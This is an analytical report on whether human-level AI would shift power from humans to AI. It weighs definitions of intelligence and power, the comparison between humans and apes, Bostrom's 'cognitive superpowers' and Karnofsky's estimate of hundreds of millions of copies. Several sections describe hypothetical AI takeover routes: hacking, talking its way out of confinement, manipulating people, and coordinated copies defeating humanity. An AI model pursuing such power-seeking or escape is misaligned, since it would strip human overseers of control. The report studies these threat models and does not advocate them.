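# Whether human-level AI would shift intelligence and power from humans to AI

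## What intelligence, power and human level mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the intellectual work that only people could do a few years ago. If AI comes to match people at thinking, will it also gain the power people now have over the economy, governments and the direction civilisation takes? Some researchers expect so, because they believe humans run the planet thanks to their intelligence. Others reply that the most intelligent people are rarely in charge. Much of the dispute depends on what "intelligence", "power" and "human-level" mean, and writers use these words in different senses.

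### Intelligence without power built in

A popular definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, links intelligence to power without any evidence about the world. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) recounts a conversation in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point, adding that by this definition nobody in history was more intelligent than Stalin.

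If intelligence is defined as the ability to get what you want, then the claim that a more intelligent AI would have more power is true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

Patel had not picked a careless definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their wording among the closest to a consensus in the field. Their mathematical version, in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), fares better than the slogan:

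$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment with a goal built into it. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward is finite. Stalin's career is one agent's result in one environment, which included the Soviet Communist Party. To score him by the formula, you would have to put the same mind in a vast number of other starting positions. He might do well in them, but he would not necessarily come first. Legg and Hutter had already argued in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that coping with one fixed and known environment is not intelligence. Nobody can run the test, since $K$ is not computable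 and researchers can only approximate it. In practice people judge intelligence by who got their way, which makes the reasoning circular again.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) runs into the same difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. A reader objected that wealth and power also let people reach improbable goals, so Yudkowsky suggested dividing the score by the resources the agent used. A commenter named Robin said division was too crude and suggested using a production function from economics, which gives output as a function of several inputs. It can show how much output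 rises when one input rises and the others stay fixed.

Robin's suggestion carries over to power. Write

$$P=f(c,r,a,n)$$

where $P$ is power, $c$ is cognitive ability, $r$ is money and machines, $a$ is authority and $n$ is the number of agents working together. The claim that intelligence brings power becomes a claim about $\partial P/\partial c$, the rate at which power rises with cognitive ability while the other inputs hold still. That rate could be large or close to zero, and it could depend heavily on how much authority the agent already has. Yudkowsky had a fair complaint about this approach, which is that creative minds often find a route to their goal that uses different inputs altogether, so $f$ itself may shift. Still, the equation turns a truism into something evidence can bear on.

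In this report, "cognitive ability" means skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, regardless of its holder's resources or authority. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly excludes "achieving objectives".

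Patel also sees a danger in defining intelligence too narrowly. If it means only the handling of abstract concepts, he points out, then the most powerful people in the world plainly do not have the most of it, since physicists are not in charge. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that the relevant difference is between humans and mice, not between nerds and jocks, and that charisma comes from the brain as much as engineering skill does. That seems right, and counting charisma as intelligence need not make the definition circular again, as long as one measures charisma by how well an unknown speaker does with strangers and not by, say, a president's hold on an army, which comes mostly from the office.

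Among humans, ability does have some connection to standing. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites research that puts cognitive ability among the strongest predictors of a person's education, income and occupational status. Patel suspects that abstract intelligence correlates with extreme power even more weakly than height does. Both could be true, because an ability can help someone enter a well-paid profession and still have little to do with which people in such professions become head of state.

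### Power to act and power over people

Carlsmith's working definition of power is roughly whatever is useful to many agents with many different goals, given their environment. Money is the standard example because almost anyone can use it for almost anything, while a stamp collection helps few people with few goals. What counts as power depends on the environment, since cash is useless on a desert island. Carlsmith warns that the tasks that yield real power can change quickly as technology and society change.

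This is a definition of power-to, the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Political theorists often mean power-over instead, the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the two and adds that power over someone is not always bad for them. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who has power over the players without disempowering them. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

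Bales then distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems became powerful. The first is *domination*, which is illegitimate power over someone. He leaves open what exactly makes power illegitimate, but one sign is that its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. AI systems that controlled a country's weapons and forced its people to work for them would dominate those people.

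*Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, having friends and doing something worthwhile. If more resources always helped an AI system achieve its goal, it might take land, minerals and energy without limit, which could incapacitate people even if it never gave them an order.

Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean the loss of collective control, which is humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-scale civilisation. Life on Earth might go very well, yet humans would have no say in nearly everything that happened. A human dictator who used AI to seize the whole world would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

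Bales shows that AI can gain power without humans losing any. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients, who are now alive and well. If an AI system found the cure instead, both it and the patients would gain power-to, and nobody would lose any. A new mining technology can work the same way if it makes more metal available to everyone. Domination, however, always has a loser. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and that is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. An argument that starts from AI gaining power-to and concludes that humans will be under its power therefore uses "power" in two different senses.

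The cancer case shows only that humans would not automatically lose power. Some resources are scarce, so one party's purchase leaves less for others. An AI system could also spend an honestly earned fortune on gaining power over people, just as human billionaires can buy newspapers. Bales accepts both possibilities, but he thinks a radical loss of human power becomes likely only on strong assumptions, above all that some AI systems have goals so vast in time and scale that no amount of resources would satisfy them.

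### Why "human-level" is not a single line

Carlsmith lists several things people mean by "human-level AI". Some mean a system that is in some general way as intelligent as a person. Others mean a system that can do anything a given person can do, which leaves open whether that person is average or the best there is. His own preference is a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presses the complaint about the missing comparison: people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common and equally slippery label for much the same idea.)

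*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. In this report, human-level AI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person could do while working remotely from a computer. This standard is demanding because the AI must match a skilled accountant at accounting and a skilled programmer at programming. It also leaves out physical work, so an AI that meets it might still depend on people for physical tasks.

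Even with the comparison fixed, AI does not reach human level at every task on the same date. *A Definition of AGI* describes the profile of AI models as "jagged" because in 2025 they were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates depth of performance separately from breadth of tasks. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. An AI that is exactly human-level at everything will probably never exist, because by the time a system matches skilled people at its weakest task, it will be far better than them at others, as calculators have long been at arithmetic.

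Evidence from late 2026 fits this picture. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to the article, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast in public models and becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original plot, the length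 of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that the updated plot shows some abilities still growing exponentially.

AI models lag behind on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A single model's abilities can look just as uneven. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work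 out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. So even on one test, a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. Percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and none of these scores establishes whether AGI has arrived. But public models could not yet design a useful test, which is ordinary remote work for a skilled researcher, so by the definition used here they are not yet human-level in all areas.

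### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that power will shift from humans to AI runs as follows.

1. AI reaches human level.
2. AI then exceeds people in cognitive ability, in number or in speed.
3. That advantage converts into power.
4. AI gains that power at human expense.

If all four premises hold, humanity loses some or all of its collective control. The definitions matter because a careless one makes a premise trivially true. If intelligence meant the ability to get what you want, greater intelligence would bring power by definition. Similarly, every gain in power for AI would be a loss for someone if all power were power over others.

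The numbered order is not strict. AI already beats people at some tasks though it has not matched them at every task, and it can get faster without gaining any new ability. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first championed AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. Carlsmith does not require human-level AI, only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.

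The four premises also include no claim about what AI systems would want. Carlsmith's own argument has six premises, and several concern whether AI systems would seek power that their makers never meant them to have. In April 2021 he put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Those estimates cover much more than whether ability converts into power, and a reader who doubts that AI would seek power can still ask whether it could gain it.

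People who hold that greater intelligence brings control accept all four premises and expect AI to gain power by being more capable than humans. Those who think human-level AI would be enough also accept all four, but in premise 2 they rely on the number and speed of AIs and don't need them to be smarter than people. The writer Holden Karnofsky, for example, argues from the size of an AI population. Those who trace power to tools, institutions and trust can accept the first two premises but reject the third as stated, because they think an advantage in thinking yields little power until people give AI authority and equipment. Those who expect people to lose power without any conquest accept all four premises, but they think the third would come true through people handing over decisions because AI makes them well and cheaply.

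## The view that greater intelligence brings control, and the comparison with apes

Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans now decide whether gorillas have any forest left to live in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and he asks how gorillas feel about it. Edoardo Campanella notes in the Taipei Times (2024) that the two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans evolved much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, humanity's fate would depend more on a superintelligence, meaning an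 AI far more capable than people at almost everything, than on humans.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Russell is right that being better at one mental skill did not protect chimpanzees. But his answer doesn't establish which skills gave humans power over them, and critics of the comparison think the people who use it have picked the wrong ones.

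### How intelligence would turn into power

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the comparison into an explicit argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AI will eventually do those things better. If it does not want to obey people, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument and breaks it into four claims:

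1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs, less confident that the AIs would gain control if they had large-scale goals that conflicted with ours, and least confident that they would have such goals. He thinks the outcome also depends on how fast AI develops, how tightly people constrain it and how well they cooperate. He adds that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence.

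Carlsmith gives a two-line version of the argument, which says that AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He likes it as an aid to intuition but admits that it is very far from airtight. It also assumes the point in dispute, that AIs would be more powerful than humans.

Bostrom tries to supply the missing step. In a short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, he argued that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind, so human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. His book goes further and lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them.

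| Superpower | How it would bring power |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | The AI improves its own abilities and can then develop the other five. |
| Strategising | It makes plans that reach distant goals and overcome opposition. |
| Social manipulation | It wins human supporters, talks its way out of confinement and steers what people decide. |
| Hacking | It steals computing hardware, money and infrastructure, or breaks out of human control. |
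| Technology research | It invents weapons, surveillance systems and space transport. |
| Economic productivity | It earns money and spends it on gaining control. |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do put together. An AI with the hacking superpower would outclass all the world's security teams combined. It is easy to believe that such an AI would be powerful, but much harder to say whether any AI would be that capable, or how much power an AI would have if it could beat every individual hacker but not all of them together.

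One member of the reading group feared an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would shut its stock markets for good before it let one trader become so dominant, and that anyone who wanted shares would then have to turn up in person and sign on paper. Whether or not governments would act so firmly, the reply is a good one, because money gives its owner power only as long as other people honour it.

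Yudkowsky and Soares state the view in its boldest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025): "Human intelligence is the source of all our power, all our technology." By intelligence they mean skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. In their parable, gods compete by designing species. The god of the hominids predicts that his apes will walk on the Moon. The god of the redwoods scoffs that nobody can think their way into orbit, since an animal would first have to evolve a metabolism that refines rocket fuel. Humans built refineries instead of evolving such a metabolism. If someone objected that an AI has no hands, Yudkowsky and Soares would similarly answer that a good enough mind gets its tools made outside its body.

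### Why AI would not stop at human level

All this concerns AI that exceeds people, so its proponents need a reason to think AI will not level off once it matches them. Their reason is that biology set the limits of the human brain, and those limits do not apply to machines. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with speed. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations, the machine would still come out ahead by a factor of

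$$\frac{10^9}{10^3\times 10^2}=10^4$$

That is ten thousand times faster. This comparison is between components rather than working systems, but it shows that neurons run far below the physical limit on speed.

Size also limits human brains, because heads could not grow much larger and still fit through the birth canal, whereas a company can build a bigger data centre. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains. OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is about five successive fourfold increases, yet GPT-4's advance over GPT-2 was plainly not five times the step from chimpanzee to human. Size therefore matters, but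 it cannot fully explain why humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees.

Design can improve too. A person has around a hundred billion neurons and still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers, so the brain uses its hardware poorly for some purposes. Developers can also copy an AI, and AI can help to design its successors, neither of which has a close parallel in human evolution. These are good reasons to expect AI to go beyond human level, as it already has in some fields. But they do not show that each further gain in intelligence brings as much power as the last, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power.

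The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts a related assumption, that all humans sit close together on the scale of intelligence with a vast space above them. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* he tests it on chess, where Elo ratings measure skill. If a player's rating is $D$ points below an opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

A beginner at chess has a rating of around 300. Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, and estimates put perfect play at about 3600. So the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfection. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

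Vinding makes a fair case that the range of human ability is wide, at least in chess. However, a player only a short distance beyond the best human would dominate the game. Carlsen is 718 rating points below a perfect player, which gives him an expected score of only 1.6%, so he would lose almost every game. Politics lacks the fixed rules and equal starting positions of chess, so applying either lesson to governing a country requires further argument.

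### Brains or culture

The most serious objection to the comparison with apes is that it attributes the achievements of culture to individual brains. Other animals learn from each other, but human culture is cumulative, meaning that knowledge and tools build up over generations. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams writes that the height of chimpanzee culture is fishing for termites with twigs, as it was ten thousand years ago, while humans have gone from stone tools to spacecraft over the same period.

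Brains alone don't easily explain when humans became powerful. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For about 94% of their history, people with brains much like ours did not farm. In *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes their later rise to cultural evolution, and adds that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from any increase in innate intelligence.

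Chapman overstates the first point. As a member of the Bostrom reading group observed, early humans, unlike chimpanzees, spread all over the planet. Fire, clothing and stone tools let them live in climates that would have killed any other ape. But Chapman is right about the recent past, because human brains cannot have changed enough in ten thousand years to account for cities, engines and nuclear weapons.

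Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has worked out the cultural explanation in most detail. The discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recounts several cases from his book *The Secret of Our Success*. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died unless they could learn from the locals, although their brains were no worse. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once their population fell below a certain size, because people had too few others to learn from, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

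Vinding concludes that AI cannot be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He calls the inventions of symbolic language and of technology that each generation improves steps from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so he argues that a better mind could only refine the prediction. Humans also went from harvesting no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and in his view AI could only increase the amount.

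The difference may be only one of quantity, but it could still matter a great deal. A country that produced a hundred times as much energy as its neighbours would differ from them only in quantity, and they would have good reason to worry. Vinding argues more convincingly that future AI need not be incomprehensible to people, because physics, economics and game theory apply to it as well. But understanding an opponent in general terms gives little protection, since a person can learn how a chess program works and still lose to it.

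Comparisons among other animals give little support to the view that greater intelligence brings control. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* identifies no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a region controls it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a similar point from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis argues that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable power. He writes that Bostrom expects the relation of AI to humans to be like that of a man to a mouse, "but what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not control it.

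Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the human case involved a threshold, which they compare to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to $k$ new ones on average, $N_0$ neutrons become $N_0k^n$ after $n$ generations. When $k$ is 0.99, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. When $k$ is 1.01, they multiply to 21 billion. A tiny, smooth change in $k$ therefore makes an enormous difference. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know what took humans over their threshold. It might have been communication, abstract thought, several things together or something nobody has considered.

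Knowledge may well behave similarly. If a group forgets discoveries slightly faster than it makes them, nothing builds up, but if it makes them slightly faster than it forgets them, its knowledge can grow for thousands of years. A modest change in the brain and a long growth of culture would then be parts of the same explanation. This also supports Vinding's argument, because humans are already above the threshold. AI might make knowledge grow much faster, which could matter enormously, but that growth is already under way.

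### What children do that apes do not

Experiments give some idea of what changed in the brain. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the idea that humans differ from other apes mainly in social skills that let them take part in a culture. Their subjects were 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children of about two and a half who could not yet read. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, and the tests took five hours, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

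*The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same tests, describes the battery's sixteen tasks. Ten are physical and include tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. The other six are social, such as copying a person's solution to a problem or following a pointing finger. According to Scientific American's *No Monkeying Around*, the species did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were more than twice as competent on the social ones.

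If greater general intelligence explained all of humans' advantage over apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues took their result as evidence against that explanation. Still, the experiment compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. A child who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical reasoning before the age of three will soon be far better at it, although language and teaching will have helped. The social tasks also relied on human demonstrators and gestures, which probably put the apes at a disadvantage.

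The test may also be too coarse to measure general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Ravens did too. Either apes gain surprisingly little from their larger brains, as Davis might expect, or the test misses what they gain. The finding about social skills has held up better. Wobber (2014) tracked how children's and apes' abilities develop with age and found that the two groups differ more in the social tasks than in the physical ones, with some social skills appearing early in children.

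National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* describes an experiment on cumulative culture by Lewis Dean, then at the University of St Andrews. Dean gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages of increasing difficulty, each building on the solution to the one before. Several groups of children reached the hardest stage, while the chimpanzees and capuchins rarely got past the easiest. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and shared their rewards, and those who did so more got further. Solving a puzzle box is much simpler than developing technology over generations, but the experiment does show children building on earlier solutions when they were too young to have invented much alone.

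### Whether culture would favour AI as well

The cultural explanation changes which cognitive ability mattered, but it still relies on cognitive ability, because teaching, copying and talking depend on the brain. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich describes the human capacity for culture as a specialised product of natural selection, and he believes that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Bostrom's argument already allows for this. According to a summary in the reading group's discussion, he thinks slightly better mental faculties let humans pass on culture better, and that culture then made them powerful.

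This may make little difference to the worry about AI. A participant in the same discussion asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when the decisive change might have been in storing and communicating information. If so, she reasoned, more bandwidth and better storage and retrieval should themselves bring great power, and computers are good at all three. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, where they claim only that AI will probably eventually acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities.

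AI also does not have to spend 200,000 years building a culture, because developers train it on a large part of what humanity has written. One commenter on the chimpanzee post pointed out that a powerful language model built in 1950 might have achieved very little, since there was no internet for it to learn from. Access to human writing cannot by itself give AI an advantage over people, because they have it too. To get ahead, AI would have to add to human knowledge faster than people can keep up, or withhold what it learned.

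Some people doubted that AI could add much to human culture. *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, an essay written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argued that existing AI models could build up new knowledge only within the limited text they could process at once, or when developers retrained them. Since then, AI systems have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so AI now adds to human culture. However, a published proof is open to everyone and gives AI no power over anybody.

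A difference in speed could still give some minds more control than others that are equally capable. Another commenter on the same post imagined waking for one day a month while everyone else lived normally, and thought he would be overwhelmed within a few of his own days. He would have no say in most of what happened, though his mind would be as good as anyone's. Something similar could happen to people if AI did most of the world's thinking and acted on it before they could follow.

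The history of humans and other apes shows that one species can lose control of its future to another without a war, and without being worse at everything. It doesn't show how much power increases with cognitive ability above the human level, because it is a single case and culture accounts for much of humans' power over other apes. People also build AI and own the machines it runs on, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans and could not have switched them off. Bostrom himself counts making the first move as humanity's one advantage.

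Conquests among humans may be a better comparison than apes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention them in passing, writing that small differences in how long groups have been accumulating technology can leave one side with guns and the other without. The people on both sides had the same kind of brain. If a lead in technology alone can give one side that much power, an AI no more intelligent than a person might gain it too, provided its technology got far enough ahead.

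## The view that human-level ability is enough because AI can be copied

Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he describes Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, then argues that the danger does not depend on them. He expects that once one human-level AI exists, its makers could soon run hundreds of millions of copies, which could earn money, do research and make plans on a scale that rivals human civilisation. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would worry about them even if they had ordinary brains and could never come to Earth.

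Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want this and work together, though assuming they work together is a large assumption. The comparison with apes was about the effect of raising cognitive ability, $c$, in the equation $P=f(c,r,a,n)$. Karnofsky instead keeps $c$ at the human level and raises $n$, the number of agents. He expects $r$ (money and machines) to rise as a result, because AIs that do skilled work earn money, which can buy hardware to run more AIs.

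### How Karnofsky gets to 300 million copies

Developing an AI takes far more computation than using it, much as Microsoft spent a fortune writing Windows and a customer can run it on a laptop. A developer who has just finished training a model therefore has a great deal of hardware free to run it. The number of copies that this hardware could run for a year is the computation used in training, divided by what one copy uses in a year:

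$$N=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{run}}\times \text{seconds in a year}}=\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}\approx 3.2\times 10^{8}$$

That is about 300 million copies. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. He imagines such an AI arriving around 2036. According to his footnote, $10^{14}$ operations per second is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for running it, and $10^{30}$ operations is ten times her central estimate of what a developer could afford for training that year. Both choices raise the count. With $10^{15}$ and $10^{29}$, the same division gives about 3 million copies. Karnofsky says Cotra's central assumptions would give an even higher figure than his, because under them human-level AI would arrive later and take more computation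 to train.

He notes that 300 million copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. In one respect he understates his case, because the copies would run day and night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as almost 1.3 billion full-time employees.

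### The same sum with today's hardware

Karnofsky's inputs were guesses about 2036, and real figures can now replace them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about $5\times 10^{26}$ operations, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

Running a model has turned out to be cheap as well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The same article puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 that wrote as fast as a person thinks would therefore use between 0.8 and 5 trillion operations a second, which is 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky supposed. Combining Grok 4's training with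 GPT-5's running cost gives

$$N=\frac{5\times 10^{26}}{(0.8\text{ to }5)\times 10^{12}\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}\approx 3\text{ to }20\text{ million}$$

The estimated number of copies falls from hundreds of millions to millions because training runs are still much smaller than $10^{30}$ operations, and the low computation needed to run each copy only partly offsets this. The number may soon rise, because training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run of $10^{30}$ operations would come around 2030. But larger models usually take more computation to run, so the number of copies would probably grow more slowly than training computation.

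A single training run is an odd yardstick anyway, since nothing stops people from running a model on chips that had no part in training it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's stock of AI chips in units of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do at most about $2\times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second. At Karnofsky's running cost, 15 million of them working flat out could support

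$$\frac{15\times 10^{6}\times 2\times 10^{15}}{10^{14}}=300\text{ million copies,}$$

which is, by coincidence, his own figure. Epoch AI assumes that chips running language models achieve only 5 to 30% of their peak, which brings the number down to between 15 and 90 million. So by early 2026 the world probably already had the hardware for tens of millions of human-level AIs, if anyone had known how to build one and it had cost what Karnofsky guessed.

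The newest estimate is based on the supply of memory chips, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many AI chips could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using leading models. These agents could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

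These totals cover all the chips shipped in three years, while Karnofsky was thinking of one developer's hardware. Even so, an AI population in the same range as a large country's, as he imagined, doesn't require unusual assumptions about computing power. The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

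### Why a copy is not a worker

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. To run a "copy", a computer uses those numbers to process one stream of text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how one system of linked chips can process many streams in parallel. Every copy has the same abilities but its own context, which is the text it has received or produced so far. It has no information about what the other copies are doing unless someone or something provides it. Li and Bye count one copy running continuously as one "agent".

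The number of AI sessions equivalent to one human worker depends heavily on how one measures work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so simple division gives about 80 million digital workers.

A token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, though. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks from METR on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Blending the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, $10^{15}$ operations a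 second, gives only about 100,000 workers. The highest of these answers is 800 times the lowest, although the hardware is the same in every case.

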